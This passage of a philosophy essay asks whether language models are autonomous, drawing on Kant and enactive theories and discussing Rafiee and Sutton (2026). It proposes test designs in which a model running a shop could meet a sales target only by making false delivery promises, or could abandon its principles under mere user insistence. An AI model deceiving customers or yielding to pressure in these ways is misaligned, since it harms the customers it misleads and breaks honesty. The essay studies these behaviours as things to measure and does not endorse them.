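Their argument about values is stronger. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't critically revise. On Kant's view, however, such people are still autonomous, and like the wife who stopped deferring to her husband, they may come to question what they were taught. The comparison is therefore evidence against autonomy in language models only if the models really can't criticize what they have learned, which we can at least partly test.

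### Testing a stated principle

Some developers publish the values they want their models to have, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Both documents give reasons for many of their rules. These reasons explain what the developers intend, but a model's ability to repeat them doesn't show that it acts on them. Formosa and his co-authors similarly argue that a model doesn't acquire self-respect by producing the words "I respect myself".

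Researchers could compare what a model says with what it does. They could ask it whether a seller may promise a delivery date that she knows she can't meet, then have it run a shop that can reach its sales target only by making such promises. If the model says the promise is wrong but makes it anyway, its stated principle isn't guiding its choices. If it refuses, they could repeat the test with different wording, in a different trade, and after hundreds of unrelated tasks. A model that refuses to make a false "promise" but gives a false "estimate" has probably just learned to avoid the word "promise".

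Even a model that passed all these tests might resemble Kant's merchant, who is honest because it pays. The tests would be more informative if honesty sometimes required the model to give up something it was pursuing. They should also examine how the model changes its mind. Researchers could give it a sound objection to one of its principles and, in separate runs, have a user insist, without giving a reason, that the principle is wrong.

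Suppose the model gave up the principle in 60% of runs after the sound objection and in 55% after mere insistence. Pressure would then explain most of the change. If the figures were 60% and 5%, the model would be responding much more to the reason. Researchers would also have to try clever but unsound objections, since a model that accepts any fluent argument isn't assessing arguments well.

A good result would be evidence that the model applies its principle to unfamiliar cases and revises it for reasons, rather than only repeating phrases. It would not show that the model regards the principle as binding, which a tacit grasp of the Moral Law requires. Whether behaviour could ever show this depends partly on whether we think a being must be conscious of a law to be bound by it.

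A bad result would also be inconclusive, because people often break their own principles. A more revealing test would be to point out the inconsistency to the model and see what it does next. Apologizing is easy, but a model that went back to the customers it had misled and corrected the delivery dates would at least be treating its earlier conduct as a mistake.

### What a program must do to keep existing

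On a persistence account, we would ask instead whether the system's activity sustains the organization that sets its norms. Enactive theories of mind, which hold that living things perceive the world by acting in it, explain autonomy in a similar way. In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) use such theories to assess several kinds of AI, asking whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether its criteria of success come from the system itself.

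A program that learns from labelled examples fails on both counts, because people provide the correct answers and the program has no other way to tell whether it is right. A controller such as a thermostat does slightly better, because it continually measures how far it is from its target, but somebody else chose the target. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives rewards, so it can learn from much later results that an action was a mistake. But its designers still decide what it is rewarded for.

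Rafiee and Sutton group language models with the programs that learn from labelled examples, because the models imitate human writing and rely on external signals to evaluate what they produce. This grouping is too simple for models that developers train further by reinforcement. Such a model can also test its own code and detect that it doesn't work. By Rafiee and Sutton's own classification, it can evaluate some of what it does, although people still set the criteria.

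Researchers have tried to make the standards less external to the agent. Some programs reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, and others treat an outcome they reached by chance as a new goal. Rafiee and Sutton think these methods partly succeed, but that full autonomy in the enactive sense would require the standards to arise from the agent's own organization.

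A language model has to do very little to keep existing, because its parameters are stored in a file and stay the same even if nobody runs it for a year. Its operators pay for the electricity and replace faulty chips. Its answers don't maintain the hardware, so it lacks the closure found in an animal, where the heart and the rest of the body maintain each other. If we accept a persistence account, the way these systems are built is enough to show that they aren't autonomous, however well they perform.

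A useful model earns money, which gives its owner a reason to keep it running, but the model does not maintain itself. Wheat also survives because farmers find it useful, but it still grows its own roots and leaves. If we count the company as part of the system, the model may help to sustain the company that maintains it, but it is then a part with a function in the company, like a delivery van.

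Rafiee and Sutton leave open what self-maintenance would mean for an artificial agent, and mention battery charge, intact hardware and learned competence as possibilities. A robot vacuum cleaner keeps itself running by driving back to its charger, but its designers chose the battery level at which it turns back. If it runs flat, its owner can recharge it with nothing lost, whereas a cell that stops working for long enough breaks down.

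Learned competence is a more promising candidate, because it can decay. Some artificial networks lose old skills when they learn new tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent that kept learning throughout its life might therefore have to practise its old skills to keep them. If it also needed those skills to continue learning, the requirement to practise would come from its own organization and not from a choice its makers made. That requirement would still concern only what the agent must do to remain competent, and wouldn't settle whether it may lie to a customer.
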